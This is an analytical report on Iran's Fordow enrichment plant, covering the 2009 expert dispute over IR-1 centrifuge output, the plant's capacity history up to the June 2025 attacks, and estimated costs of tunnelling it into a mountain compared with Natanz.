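The full plan for Natanz was much larger. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) describes two halls of 144 cascades each, or 288 in all. Fordow had 16, one eighteenth as many. At 164 centrifuges per cascade, the Natanz total would be about 47,000, close to the 48,000 that Iranian officials talked about. At 174 per cascade, it would be about 50,000, the design figure in NTI's *Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP)*. Iran never came near the full number at Natanz, and in May 2025 it had still not begun to install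 centrifuges in the second hall.

Iran did not explain why its backup for Natanz was so much smaller than the plant it was supposed to replace.

### The 2009 dispute over what Fordow could make

At the White House briefing in September 2009, an official said Fordow was "the right size" for making enough weapon-grade uranium for "a bomb or two a year". Within ten weeks, three groups of outside analysts had published estimates of the time needed to make a first bomb from natural uranium, ranging from about six months to four years. Most of the disagreement came from differing figures for the separative work an IR-1 centrifuge does in a year.

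Barzashka and Oelrich, writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, took this number from inspectors' measurements at Natanz. Between 18 November 2008 and 30 October 2009, Iran fed 10,412 kg of uranium hexafluoride into the cascades there. It took out 814 kg of low-enriched product and 9,080 kg of tails and dumped gas, and most of the remaining 518 kg was in cold traps. The product was about 3.5% uranium-235, so the tails must have been about 0.46% for the uranium-235 to balance. With these figures, the formula for separative work gives roughly 1,800 SWU for the period, or 1,900 a year. Iran ran between 3,900 and 4,900 machines for most of that time, so each did about 0.4 to 0.5 SWU a year. Barzashka's *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow* gives 0.44.

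Earlier estimates had ranged from 1.4 to 3 SWU, according to the two analysts' article in Nuclear Engineering International. FAS's *Figuring Out Fordow* called the usual sources for the higher figures hearsay at best and circular citation at worst. At 0.44 SWU, Fordow would have needed close to a century to enrich one year's fuel for a large reactor, so it looked useless for electricity. It also looked too small for bombs. Barzashka and Oelrich concluded that the plant was poorly sized for both purposes and made most sense as one of several.

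Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, replied that Fordow could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in roughly a year. They thought the IAEA's count of running machines included many that were idle or broken, which would understate the output of each working machine. They noted that Natanz's output held steady at about 2.75 kg of product a day from June to October 2009 while the number of machines fell from about 4,920 to 3,936. They put the 2009 average at 0.6 to 0.7 SWU per machine, called even that "undoubtedly too low", and thought 1.0 to 1.5 was reasonable for new cascades at Fordow.

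The steady daily output came from Iran's own logbooks, which were unreliable. Iran had logged 924 kg of product for a period in which the IAEA's calibrated measurements showed 814 kg. In *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, Barzashka and Oelrich (2009) calculated that the logbooks implied a sudden doubling in output per machine after July, to 1.0 SWU, while the calibrated data showed a rise from 0.43 to 0.49. Using the lowest machine count in each period, instead of the average, raised their result only from 0.44 to 0.47. The higher figures could be right only if at least half the machines that inspectors listed as running were idle. Barzashka and Oelrich had a much stronger case than their critics about Natanz's performance in 2009, but they had only an assumption that Iran would improve slowly to suggest that Fordow would perform the same way.

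The analysts also disagreed about how much uranium a bomb needs. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) assumed 16 kg of highly enriched uranium, and Albright and Brannan allowed 15 to 25 kg. Barzashka and Oelrich used the IAEA's significant quantity of 27.8 kg. Barzashka defended this figure by arguing that a bomb with less material needs a more sophisticated design, which takes longer to develop and would almost certainly require a test. The time saved on enrichment would then go into design work.

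The choice of tails made a smaller difference. With tails at 0.3%, a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 193 SWU. With tails at 0.5%, as Albright and Brannan assumed, it takes about 154 SWU but nearly twice as much natural uranium. They argued that a state with few centrifuges and plenty of uranium would accept the waste.

The table compares the estimates for 3,000 machines starting from natural uranium. The last column recalculates each for the same target, a significant quantity with tails at 0.3%.

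| Estimate | SWU per machine per year | Uranium per bomb | Time to first bomb on the analysts' own assumptions | Time on the common basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barzashka and Oelrich | 0.44 | 27.8 kg | 3.4 to 4 years | 4.1 years |
| Iran Watch, rate achieved at Natanz | 0.5 | 16 kg | 2 years | 3.6 years |
| Albright and Brannan, low case | 0.6 to 0.7 | 15 to 25 kg | 1 to 2 years | 2.6 to 3.0 years |
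| Albright and Brannan, preferred case | 1.0 to 1.5 | 15 to 25 kg | ½ to 1¼ years | 1.2 to 1.8 years |
| Iran Watch, estimated capability of the IR-1 | 2 | 16 kg | ½ year | 0.9 years |

The two estimates based on recent performance at Natanz nearly agree when they use the same target. The remaining differences come from how much each analyst expected the centrifuges to improve. That assumption also affects other published figures, such as the estimates NTI quotes that a completed Natanz could make 500 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. That output would require 1.5 to 2 SWU from every machine.

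The IR-1 improved but never reached the levels Albright and Brannan thought reasonable. Voûte and Lincy later estimated its output at 0.8 SWU per machine per year, and the 2025 analysis by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso works out to about 0.9. At that rate, 3,000 machines would need two years to make a significant quantity from natural uranium, half as long as the 2009 data implied and twice as long as Albright and Brannan had said.

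The American claim is harder to judge because the officials did not say what uranium the plant would use as feed. With natural uranium and 16 kg per bomb, each machine would have to produce 1.1 to 2.1 SWU a year to make one or two bombs a year, which is two to five times what the machines at Natanz were achieving. An output of 0.44 SWU per machine would be enough for about one and a half such bombs a year if the plant started with reactor-grade uranium. Albright and Brannan doubted that the officials had meant this, since inspectors would notice the material leaving Natanz.

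The archive later showed that Iran's military planners had intended exactly this. According to Israeli officials, one document puts the plant's output at 45 kg of weapon-grade uranium hexafluoride a year, containing about 30 kg of uranium, from 3% feed. If the tails were at the natural level, this would require about 1,800 SWU a year, or 0.6 per machine. The planners seem to have expected fairly modest performance from the IR-1, closer to Barzashka and Oelrich's figure than to most published figures.

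### One bomb's worth, worked through

The effect of the feed is easiest to see with the 2009 numbers. At 0.44 SWU each, 3,000 machines give 1,320 SWU a year. One significant quantity from natural uranium, with tails at 0.3%, takes about 5,360 SWU:

5,360 ÷ 1,320 ≈ 4.1 years

The 3.4-year figure in Nuclear Engineering International is based on Natanz's actual tails assay of 0.46%, which lowers the work required to about 4,450 SWU.

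Now suppose that Fordow starts with 3.5% uranium from Natanz and lets its tails come out at 0.711%, the natural level, so that they can go back to Natanz as ordinary feed. Making 27.8 kg at 90% then uses 890 kg of feed and leaves 862 kg of tails. The value function V is 1.758 for the product, 4.869 for the tails and 3.085 for the feed, so the separative work is

27.8 × 1.758 + 862 × 4.869 − 890 × 3.085 ≈ 1,500 SWU

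and the time is

1,500 ÷ 1,320 ≈ 1.1 years, or about 14 months.

Starting with 890 kg of 3.5% material, the same machines in the same hall finish in a little over a quarter of the time. Making that material from natural uranium takes the other 3,860 SWU, and that work must come first.

### Why Fordow needed Natanz

For every SWU done at Fordow, the plant that makes its 3.5% feed has to do about 2.6. Fordow would have needed about 780 kg of that feed to run for a year. Natanz, with some 4,000 centrifuges running, was producing about 580 kg a year in 2009, only three quarters of what Fordow needed. Natanz's entire production since 2007 would have been enough for about one and a third significant quantities.

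A plant of Fordow's size therefore made sense only if a large plant supplied it with enriched uranium. Albright and colleagues estimate that Fordow would have made less than 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, which is too little for a bomb. The archive plan called for 30 kg.

The dependence also weakened the secrecy, since inspectors were watching the low-enriched uranium at Natanz. Natural uranium hexafluoride was no easier to get secretly, because inspectors also monitored the conversion plant at Isfahan that made it. A fully secret route to a bomb would have needed a secret conversion plant as well.

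Barzashka and Oelrich argued that if Iran expected inspectors to catch it diverting uranium, speed would matter most, so it would do better to expel them and use the much larger Natanz plant. Albright and Brannan answered that Iran would then also expect bombing, which Fordow was more likely to survive. But with 2009 centrifuges, Fordow would have had to survive for over a year to produce one significant quantity, even if Iran already had the uranium.

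In Nuclear Engineering International, Barzashka and Oelrich suggested that such a small plant could make sense if Iran built more like it or installed better centrifuges. Iran had just announced ten more enrichment plants, and they took the announcement seriously. Even ten plants of Fordow's size would have had trouble fuelling one reactor, but they would have suited a modest weapons programme. This didn't establish what Iran intended. If Fordow's purpose was to deter an attack on Natanz, it had to preserve Iran's ability to make bomb material, since that was what the attacker feared. A backup for a purely civil programme might therefore be the same size as a weapons plant.

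As far as its declarations show, Iran never built the network. It instead increased Fordow's capacity with better centrifuges. Just before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had three declared enrichment plants, one at Fordow and two at Natanz.

### From 2011 to 2021: a hall that Iran mostly left idle

Iran kept changing its plans for the hall before it enriched anything there. In October 2009 it declared 16 cascades to enrich uranium up to 5%. A year later it reduced this to eight and planned to use the other half of the plant for research on newer centrifuges. In June 2011 it said the eight cascades would enrich uranium to 20%, and a fourth declaration covered enrichment to both 3.5% and 20%.

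By early 2014, about twelve years after the first visible digging, Iran had installed about 2,700 IR-1s, which nearly filled the small plant. Only 696 of them, about a quarter, were enriching uranium. They ran in four cascades, connected in pairs to produce material close to 20%.

The 2015 agreement then stopped enrichment at Fordow for what was meant to be 15 years. Albright and colleagues report that American and allied negotiators had wanted the site closed but could not persuade Iran. According to Iran Watch, the agreement let Iran keep up to 1,044 IR-1s there. Iran could run at most 348 of them, and only to separate stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive and have uses outside the nuclear industry. The rest had to stand idle.

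The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and a year later Iran began gradually abandoning its commitments. It restarted enrichment at Fordow in November 2019 and was using all 1,044 centrifuges by January 2020. In December 2020 the plant reportedly received an order to produce 120 kg of 20% uranium a year and to install IR-6 centrifuges from Natanz. It began producing 20% uranium in January 2021 and installing the IR-6s in February. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024), the six IR-1 cascades were making 12.6 kg of 20% uranium a month by the spring of 2024, or about 150 kg a year.

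### From 2022 to 2025: 60% enrichment and the IR-6s

On 22 November 2022 Iran began enriching uranium to 60% at Fordow, using two connected IR-6 cascades with about 350 centrifuges in total. It had been doing the same at the pilot plant at Natanz since April 2021. One of the two Fordow cascades had modified pipework that made it easy to switch to higher enrichment. Iran had told the IAEA that it would use the other cascade for the final stage, but sometime after an unannounced inspection on 16 January 2023 it switched to the modified one without declaring the change.

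Inspectors also detected traces of uranium enriched to 83.7%, which Israel Hayom's *The monster in the mountain* (2025) called dangerously close to the level needed for weapons. The traces show that some gas in the cascades reached that level, but not that Iran collected any. The IAEA's accounts of the stockpile in 2025 list nothing above 60%. Going from 60% to 83.7% takes little separative work.

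The largest expansion came in 2024. In June, Iran told the IAEA that it would install eight more cascades of 174 IR-6s each within three or four weeks. Albright (2024), in *Iran’s Recent Increase in Enrichment Capacity at the Fordow Enrichment Plant*, calculated that these roughly 1,400 machines would multiply the plant's capacity by about 3.6. All eight cascades were in place by late October, which gave Fordow all 16 cascades of its declared design, ten of IR-6s and six of IR-1s. Three of the new cascades were still not enriching uranium in May 2025.

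On 5 December 2024 Iran began feeding the two cascades making 60% uranium with 20% material instead of 5%. The change required no new centrifuges, and it raised output from 4.6 kg of uranium a month to 31.9 kg, almost seven times as much.

In a 2025 analysis, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso used this jump to estimate the actual output of an IR-6. At the new rate, the two cascades would make about 388 kg of 60% uranium a year. With feed at 20% and tails at 4%, each kilogram takes about 4.5 SWU, so the cascades were producing about 1,740 SWU a year, or 5 per machine. That is half of what Iran claims for the IR-6, but still nearly six times the output of an IR-1.

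The faster rate depended on a stock of 20% uranium that Iran had taken years to build up, much as the plant had earlier depended on feed from Natanz. The two cascades making 60% uranium consumed 112 kg of 20% uranium a month, while the plant's IR-1s made 12 kg. Iran's stock of 20% uranium hexafluoride, measured by its uranium content, fell from 839 kg in October 2024 to 184 kg on 13 June 2025.

### The two sites before the attacks

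The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, was the last quarterly report before the attacks. It is the source for the cascade and production figures. The totals for installed machines come from the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, and the enrichment capacity figures are estimates by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso for February 2025. Between February and May, the number of working cascades at Fordow stayed the same, while the main plant at Natanz started four more.

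| | Fordow | Natanz, main plant | Natanz, pilot plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cascades installed, May 2025 | 16 | 101 | 8 |
| Machines installed, June 2025 | About 2,700 | About 17,000 | – |
| Machines enriching, February 2025 | 2,264 | 13,496 | 1,120 |
| Capacity of those machines, SWU per year | 7,345 | 33,418 | 4,830 |
| Uranium hexafluoride up to 5%, 8 February to 16 May 2025 | 229 kg | 2,671 kg | 243 kg |
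| Uranium hexafluoride up to 60%, same period | 166.6 kg | None | 19.2 kg |

Fordow had 13% of Iran's working centrifuges and 16% of its working capacity, but it made 90% of the uranium enriched to 60%. Almost all of Fordow's share came from about 350 IR-6s, fewer than 2% of the centrifuges Iran had installed. This division of work between the two plants was close to the one in the 2001 draft agreement, except that inspectors were now watching both.

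Iran had also started to duplicate the early stages of enrichment at Fordow. From December 2024 it used some of the new IR-6s to enrich natural uranium to 5%, and by May 2025 five cascades were doing this. The IR-1s took 5% material to 20%, and the original pair of IR-6 cascades took it to 60%. For the first time the hall contained a complete chain from natural uranium to 60%. But its stages were badly out of balance, and Natanz still made nearly twelve times as much 5% uranium as Fordow.

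How quickly Fordow could enrich enough uranium for a bomb depended mainly on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. With all 16 cascades running, including the three that had not started, the plant would have had a capacity of a little over 9,000 SWU a year, enough to produce about 1.7 significant quantities a year from natural uranium. In June 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that if Fordow started from the 60% enriched uranium Iran had already accumulated, it could produce enough for a first weapon in two to three days and for nine weapons in three weeks, as Béchard reported in Scientific American.

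Iran Watch shows the same effect for a hypothetical secret site with 3,132 centrifuges, slightly more than Fordow had. Making enough material for five weapons would take at least 15 days from uranium enriched to 60%, 153 days from uranium enriched to 5%, and 496 days from natural uranium.

### More capacity in the same hall

Iran had about 2,700 centrifuges at Fordow in both 2014 and 2025. The table shows how capacity changed. It uses published figures where they exist and otherwise assumes 0.9 SWU a year for each IR-1 and 5 for each IR-6.

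| Date | Machines enriching uranium | Capacity, SWU per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 design, at the rate then achieved at Natanz | 3,000 IR-1s (planned) | 1,320 |
| Early 2014 | 696 IR-1s | About 600 |
| 2016 to late 2019 | None | 0 |
| January 2020 | 1,044 IR-1s | About 900 |
| November 2022 | 1,044 IR-1s and about 350 IR-6s | About 2,700 |
| February to May 2025 | 1,044 IR-1s and about 1,220 IR-6s | 7,345 |
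| If Iran had replaced the last IR-1s and run every cascade | About 2,700 IR-6s | About 13,500 |

For most of this period, politics and the supply of good centrifuges limited Fordow's capacity more than the space in its underground hall did. Iran left much of the hall idle before the 2015 agreement and used none of it for uranium for almost four years afterwards. Space became the constraint only in 2024, when cascades occupied all 16 places.

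By then Iran could fit nearly six times the capacity into the same space, without excavating more rock, by installing IR-6 centrifuges instead of IR-1s. According to Voûte and Lincy, an IR-6 is about 1.6 metres tall with a casing 30 centimetres wide, while an IR-1 is 2.1 metres tall and 20 centimetres wide. Both fit within the half-metre spacing of the archive layout, and Iran planned 174 machines per cascade for either model. It did have to install new feed and withdrawal equipment for half of the plant. Later models might not fit under the ceiling, since the IR-8 is almost 4 metres tall and the IR-9 about 5.5.

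Better centrifuges helped Natanz in the same way, so they did not make Fordow a cheaper place to enrich uranium than an ordinary site. They did reduce Fordow's shortfall in capacity. In 2009 Fordow was a backup that could not have replaced Natanz for any purpose. By 2025 it was doing nearly four times as much separative work as all the centrifuges running at Natanz in 2009.

The September 2025 edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* describes a letter of 12 June 2025 in which Iran confirmed that it would replace Fordow's six remaining IR-1 cascades with IR-6s. Iran also planned to use the newer half of the plant to make 20% uranium, which was running short. The IAEA wrote back the same day to ask for details, and Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites the next morning.

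## What it cost to build inside the mountain

No official figure for Fordow's construction cost appears to be public. Iran has not released one, the IAEA's reports on Iran do not cover costs, and the published parts of the seized archive contain no price. A figure may exist in Persian-language budget papers, but none has appeared in the English-language literature. Every cost given for Fordow below is therefore an estimate.

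The whole Iranian programme is similarly obscure. Vaez and Sadjadpour (2013), in *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey*, attribute this to years of clandestine work and a government ban on open press coverage of the subject. The draft agreement that moved weapon-grade enrichment to the Defence Ministry also called for a budget transfer, but Albright and colleagues give no amount. When a state television interviewer asked Mohammad Eslami, the head of the AEOI, to justify the programme's expense, he answered, "We shouldn't focus on weighing costs against benefits." Sinaiee (2025), in *Money is no object for Iran's nuclear program, atomic energy chief says*, reports that a few days earlier Eslami had put the price of the Bushehr power reactor at $1.8 billion.

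An official figure for Fordow may be unreliable, since cost figures differ widely even for Bushehr, a declared plant that foreign companies built in the open. Vaez and Sadjadpour put Bushehr at almost $11 billion, six times that price, though much of the difference probably comes from inflation and from the work German firms did there in the 1970s.

War-damage estimates do not show what Fordow cost to build either. *Evaluating the Economic Damage to Iran From Operation Epic Fury* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, puts the cost of replacing Iran's military and strategic assets at about $46 billion. That total covers nuclear sites, missile factories, air bases, warships and air defences, with no separate figure for the nuclear sites.

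### Tunnels, depth and blast protection

Fordow's builders tunnelled into the side of a mountain rather than digging downwards. They excavated the centrifuge hall, 250 metres long and 13 metres wide, where there was plenty of rock overhead. Albright and Pabian noticed that the hall seems to run parallel to the ridge line, which would keep its whole length under high ground.

Nobody outside Iran has published a measured depth. Stephen's *Inside Iran's Fordow nuclear site* gives 80 to 90 metres, and *Three Things Will Determine Iran's Nuclear Future*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 80 to 110. The difference matters a good deal when choosing a bomb but has very little effect on the building cost. If the slope rises one metre for every two and a half metres of horizontal distance, ten more metres of cover require 25 more metres of access tunnel. For two tunnels, each six metres high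 and six wide, that means excavating another 1,800 cubic metres of rock, which costs about half a million dollars at the middle price used below. Once a builder has decided to go into a mountain, extra depth is cheap until rock pressure or the mountain's shape prevents digging deeper.

The entrances are the weak point of such a site. In the archive drawings, Albright and colleagues point out blast and debris traps in the tunnels, meant to weaken an explosion that reaches the inside after bombs hit the entrances. A trap is usually a dead end or side pocket near a bend. The shock wave and rubble tend to carry straight on into it, while the route to the hall turns away. Building a trap requires a little more digging and no machinery.

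A hall under a mountain also needs air, power and cooling from outside. Firstpost's *How Trump's strike has escalated Iranian nuclear threat* describes a large surface building that apparently controlled the ventilation. In 2009 inspectors found the transformers and water chillers in a separate building. This equipment is much less protected than the centrifuges, but putting it underground would have required excavating more space and removing more heat.

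The best evidence of how Iran finished its secret tunnels comes from Parchin, a military complex about 35 kilometres from Tehran. Iran built a second tunnel site there under the Amad Plan, probably to shape uranium metal into bomb parts. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues (2019) obtained about 40 pages on it from the archive. The drawings show that the crew bored the tunnel, fixed reinforcing mesh to the rock, and then lined it with concrete. Photographs show workers insulating the walls and floor of one hall.

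Iran's designers first planned to put Parchin's most sensitive workshops in the rock and half-bury its laboratories in a cut hillside. The plan marked "final" puts everything in the rock. Albright and colleagues are not certain that the second plan replaced the first, but Iran never built the half-buried part, so the planners do not seem to have been limiting their use of space in the rock very strictly.

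### What Natanz cost

Natanz, the plant to compare with Fordow, is also underground, so the comparison shows only the extra cost of building deep in rock instead of at shallow depth. Natanz's builders dug a wide pit, built concrete halls in it and covered them with earth, a method called cut-and-cover.

Geoffrey Forden, a weapons analyst at MIT, estimated the cost of Natanz in June 2009, three months before the world heard of Fordow. Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Natanz Cost?* (2009) sets out his figures:

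| Item | Forden's basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how for making centrifuges | What Iraq agreed to pay for the know-how to build an advanced solid-fuel missile | $75 million |
| Underground halls | Pits 25 metres deep at $3 per cubic yard, concrete 2 metres thick at $70 per cubic yard, and an allowance for working in a desert | $55 million |
| Centrifuges | 7,000 machines at $20,000 each | $140 million |
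| Total | | $270 million |

Forden rightly called his own methods "ugly" throughout. He took the centrifuge price from machines that Urenco, the European enrichment company, was leasing to France. A Urenco machine does perhaps a hundred times the work of an IR-1. Forden argued that this difference did not matter much, because a machine's cost depends on how hard it is for its maker to produce, and Iran was a beginner. His argument is reasonable but provides no way to check the price.

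Forden's estimate for the civil works also contains an inconsistency. He put excavation at $7 million and concrete at $37 million, a total of $44 million, and wrote that a 50% allowance for the desert raises this to $55 million, but that is an increase of only 25%. Applying the full 50% would give $66 million and raise his overall total from $270 million to $281 million, a difference well within the uncertainty of his other figures.

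At $3 per cubic yard, his $7 million for excavation pays for about 1.8 million cubic metres, which at a depth of 25 metres is a pit of roughly 71,000 square metres. That is 22 times the floor area of Fordow's main hall. It is enough for both main halls at Natanz and all of the roughly 50,000 centrifuges planned there, although Iran had installed only about 7,000 when Forden wrote. Dividing the $55 million by 7,000 instead of 50,000 changes the cost per centrifuge more than any error in his prices does.

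### A price range for Fordow's tunnels

To price an underground chamber before it is designed in detail, engineers normally multiply its volume by an excavation cost per cubic metre, then add a cost per square metre for supporting the rock and a lump sum for equipment, according to Australian Mining's *Estimating underground excavation costs*. Early estimates for mines, which are based on similar facilities in similar rock, are accurate to within 30 to 50%. An estimate for Fordow has to be rougher because even the volume is uncertain.

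The main hall has a floor of 3,250 square metres, according to the archive. Albright and colleagues do not give an area for the access tunnels, side rooms and traps, and Parchin is the only guide to how much these add. The Parchin tunnels had 4,817 square metres of floor. Access routes took up 3,172 and storage, security, electrical and ventilation rooms another 489, which left 1,156, under a quarter of the total, for laboratories, workshops and installation rooms.

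Applying this to Fordow gives three estimates for the area of the whole complex. It is about 6,900 square metres if Fordow needed the same area of access and service space as Parchin, about 9,500 if the hall is the same share of the total as all of Parchin's rooms were, and about 13,500 if the hall corresponds only to Parchin's working rooms. The height is also unpublished. An IR-1 is 2.1 metres tall, and the hall needs pipes, cranes and air ducts above the machines, so the estimate assumes an average height of 5 to 8 metres.

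The low case for tunnelling costs uses a figure from Finland, where tunnelling is cheap and builders have a lot of practice. City of Helsinki's *Urban underground space* (2014) gives an average of €100 per cubic metre for tunnels and underground spaces, or about $130 at the exchange rate of the time. This includes blasting, reinforcement, drainage and grouting (injecting cement to seal cracks against water). The middle case assumes $200 per cubic metre and the high case $400, to allow for poorer rock, smaller tunnels and a less experienced industry. There is no proper average to use instead, because each tunnel is unique and too few are finished in Europe each year for good statistics, according to the European Commission's *Annex 13 case study tunneling*.

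The Finnish price excludes a full concrete lining, blast traps and heavy doors, so the estimate adds 25%, 50% or 100% of the rock cost for them. As a check, half a metre of concrete on every surface in the middle case would take about 17,000 cubic metres, which costs $1.5 million at Forden's price for concrete. The middle allowance is nearly four times that because pouring concrete in a tunnel is slow and the allowance also has to cover the doors.

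Services, such as fans, chillers and transformers, are the least certain item because the estimate for them isn't based on any published price. They could be modest, since centrifuges use little electricity. At the density Wood, Glaser and Kemp give for such plants, Fordow's main hall would draw only about half a megawatt. The low, middle and high estimates for services are $5 million, $10 million and $30 million.

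| Estimate for Fordow | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 6,900 m² | 9,500 m² | 13,500 m² |
| Average height | 5 m | 6 m | 8 m |
| Excavated volume | 35,000 m³ | 57,000 m³ | 108,000 m³ |
| Price of rock space per m³ | $130 | $200 | $400 |
| Excavation and rock support | $4.5 million | $11.4 million | $43.2 million |
| Lining, blast traps and doors | $1.1 million | $5.7 million | $43.2 million |
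| Shell (the two items above) | $5.6 million | $17.1 million | $86.4 million |
| Ventilation, power and cooling | $5 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Total without centrifuges | $11 million | $27 million | $116 million |

The high total is eleven times the low one, which reflects how little is known. Each total combines assumptions that all err in the same direction, so the true cost is probably nearer the middle. Conditions in Iran lowered some costs and raised others. Labour was cheap, and the contractor at Parchin was apparently Khatam al-Anbiya, the construction arm of the Revolutionary Guards, so the state was partly paying itself. But sanctions made imported equipment more expensive. The Parchin crew used a tunnelling machine that Albright and colleagues identify as German.

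Even the high case is a small excavation by the standards of civil engineering. Multiconsult's *Gjovik Olympic Hall* reports that Norway removed 140,000 cubic metres of rock to build an ice rink inside a mountain for the 1994 Winter Olympics, more than twice the volume in the middle case for Fordow.

### The cost per centrifuge and per SWU

Forden did not price services at Natanz, so his $55 million should be compared with the cost of Fordow's shell alone. The comparison should also leave out his $75 million for know-how, which Iran needed only once, whatever it built. The table uses the middle case for Fordow. Its last column adds $20,000 per centrifuge at both sites to give the cost penalty for the whole plant.

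| Basis | Natanz shell | Fordow shell | Ratio of shells | Penalty with centrifuges included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per planned place (50,000 and 3,000) | $1,100 | $5,700 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Per installed machine, Natanz in mid-2009 (7,000) and Fordow in early 2014 (2,700) | $7,900 | $6,300 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Per installed machine, both in June 2025 (17,000 and 2,700) | $3,200 | $6,300 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

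Fordow cost about five times as much as Natanz per planned centrifuge. Per installed centrifuge, taking Natanz as Forden saw it, Fordow looks much cheaper, because in 2009 Natanz was a very large excavation with few machines in it. The cost per planned centrifuge is the better measure of what building in rock costs someone who means to fill the site, while the cost per installed centrifuge better reflects what Iran got for its money. Iran never filled Natanz, so it never got some of the savings that the larger site appeared to offer.

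Per planned place, estimates of the cost of Fordow's shell range from 1.7 to 26 times that of Natanz's, but estimates for the whole plant range only from 1.04 to 2.3 times. At $1,100 a place, civil works make up about 5% of the cost of a full Natanz, so making them five times as expensive adds about a fifth to the total. Including services for Fordow but not for Natanz, which is unfair to Fordow, would raise the middle estimate for the whole plant to about 1.4 times.

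Much therefore depends on Forden's weakest number. If an IR-1 really cost $5,000, the middle penalty would be about 1.8 instead of 1.2.

The same figures limit how much more Fordow could have cost than an ordinary building at ground level, which the comparison with Natanz cannot measure directly. If the surface building were free, a place at Fordow with its machine would cost $25,700 in the middle case against $20,000 for the machine alone, a ratio of about 1.3. In the high case the ratio would be 2.4. Because a surface building costs something, the actual ratios would be lower.

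Dividing the costs by separative work hardly changes the ratio between two sites that use the same machine, though it greatly changes the absolute figures. At the output Barzashka and Oelrich measured in 2009, Fordow's shell cost about $13,000 per SWU of annual capacity, and the shell and centrifuges together cost about $58,000. The cancelled American plants would have cost between $600 and $920 per SWU. Almost none of that gap is due to the mountain, because a full Natanz would have cost about $48,000 per SWU on the same basis. The IR-1 was a poor machine and Iran ran it badly. FAS estimated that it produced only 20 to 25% of the output that might be expected.

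Better centrifuges later spread the cost of the tunnel over more output. At the two plants' February 2025 capacity, the shell cost about $2,300 per SWU at Fordow and $1,650 at Natanz, a ratio of 1.4. Fordow compares better with Natanz per SWU than per planned centrifuge place, partly because IR-6s made up a large share of Fordow's machines and partly because half of Natanz was still empty. Filling Fordow with IR-6s would have lowered its cost to about $1,300 per SWU, a tenth of the figure with the 2009 machines.

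Idle machines raised the shell's cost per working centrifuge. In early 2014, when only 696 of Fordow's centrifuges were enriching uranium, the shell came to nearly $25,000 for each one, more than the cost of the centrifuge itself.

### Delay, expansion and exposure

Building Fordow inside the mountain cost Iran more through delay than through extra construction. Construction at Natanz began in the early 2000s, and NTI dates its first partial operation to February 2007, so Iran took about six years to go from digging to enriching there, compared with nine or ten at Fordow. Applying an 8% discount rate to the extra three or four years raises the middle penalty from 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.7.

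Excavating the rock caused very little of that delay. At Parchin, the crew finished excavating on 25 March 2003, eleven months after construction started on 30 April 2002. The Norwegians blasted and supported their much larger cavern in nine months. Fordow's slowest period, from 2004 to 2006, came after Iran had broken up the weapons programme that ordered the plant. Once the AEOI's version was under way, it took another four and a half to five and a half years to reach first enrichment, no longer than Natanz had needed. Even a generous allowance of one year for the mountain itself would put the penalty at about 1.3.

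Iran's next deep site has also been slow to build. Crisis Group recorded that after sabotage at Natanz in July 2020, the AEOI's head, Ali Akbar Salehi, announced that work had begun on a larger hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz". Five years later, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* described the mountain site there as in the late stages of construction. This suggests that deep sites take Iran a long time even when their existence is public, though outsiders do not know how urgently Iran was working or what else it was working on.

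Fordow was also hard to enlarge. It had room for only 16 cascades, whereas Natanz had a whole empty hall whose civil works were already paid for. Even the larger feed area that inspectors saw under construction in 2009 meant cutting into the mountain beside a finished hall, where blasting could damage what was already there. Iran eventually got more enrichment from the same space by using better centrifuges, but only after spending more than a decade developing them.

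The estimate leaves out what Natanz supplied to Fordow. Some of Fordow's first equipment came from Natanz, as did its IR-6 centrifuges. Because Fordow is so cramped, it probably also relied on Natanz to assemble centrifuges and decontaminate used parts, although there is no firm public evidence that it did. If it did, Fordow's true cost includes part of the cost of Natanz's workshops, and a builder who wanted a self-sufficient site would have to excavate room for similar workshops.

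Being found out also cost Iran money. Vaez and Sadjadpour put the cost of Iran's nuclear programme in lost oil revenue and foreign investment at well over $100 billion by 2013. Later figures are far higher: Sinaiee quotes a former Iranian official who said sanctions had cost $1.2 trillion in twelve years, and *The immense cost of Iran's nuclear program* (Kasraie, 2026) cites estimates of $2 trillion to $3 trillion. None of these totals is for Fordow alone. The Security Council had been imposing sanctions since 2006, before Fordow was made public, and the later American sanctions had several causes.

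But even one per cent of the lowest of those figures is $1 billion, about eleven times the middle estimate of the cost of the entire plant, including services and 3,000 centrifuges. It is hard to believe that Fordow was responsible for less than that, given that France threatened new sanctions on the day the plant was exposed.

Iran also suffered attacks between 2010 and 2012, when assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists and a cyberattack damaged centrifuges at Natanz. IAI, an Italian foreign-policy institute, places these events after both Fordow's exposure and Iran's decision to enrich to 20%. The order of events cannot show which of the two mattered more, or whether Israel and the United States would have acted anyway.

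### Rock, secrecy and small size

In the middle case, a place at Fordow cost $4,600 more than a place at Natanz, partly because of the rock and partly because the access tunnels served so few machines. A mountain plant with 50,000 places that needed no more access and service space than Fordow would have a shell costing about $2,200 per place, $1,100 more than Natanz. That $1,100 is the extra cost of building in rock even on a large scale. It is about a quarter of the difference, and the rest would be due to Fordow's small size. In practice, a bigger plant would need longer tunnels and more entrances, so rock accounts for at least a quarter of the difference.

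Together the two add only about 20% to the cost of an installed centrifuge, however the added cost is divided between them. Building in rock may add another 8% if it delayed the plant by a year.

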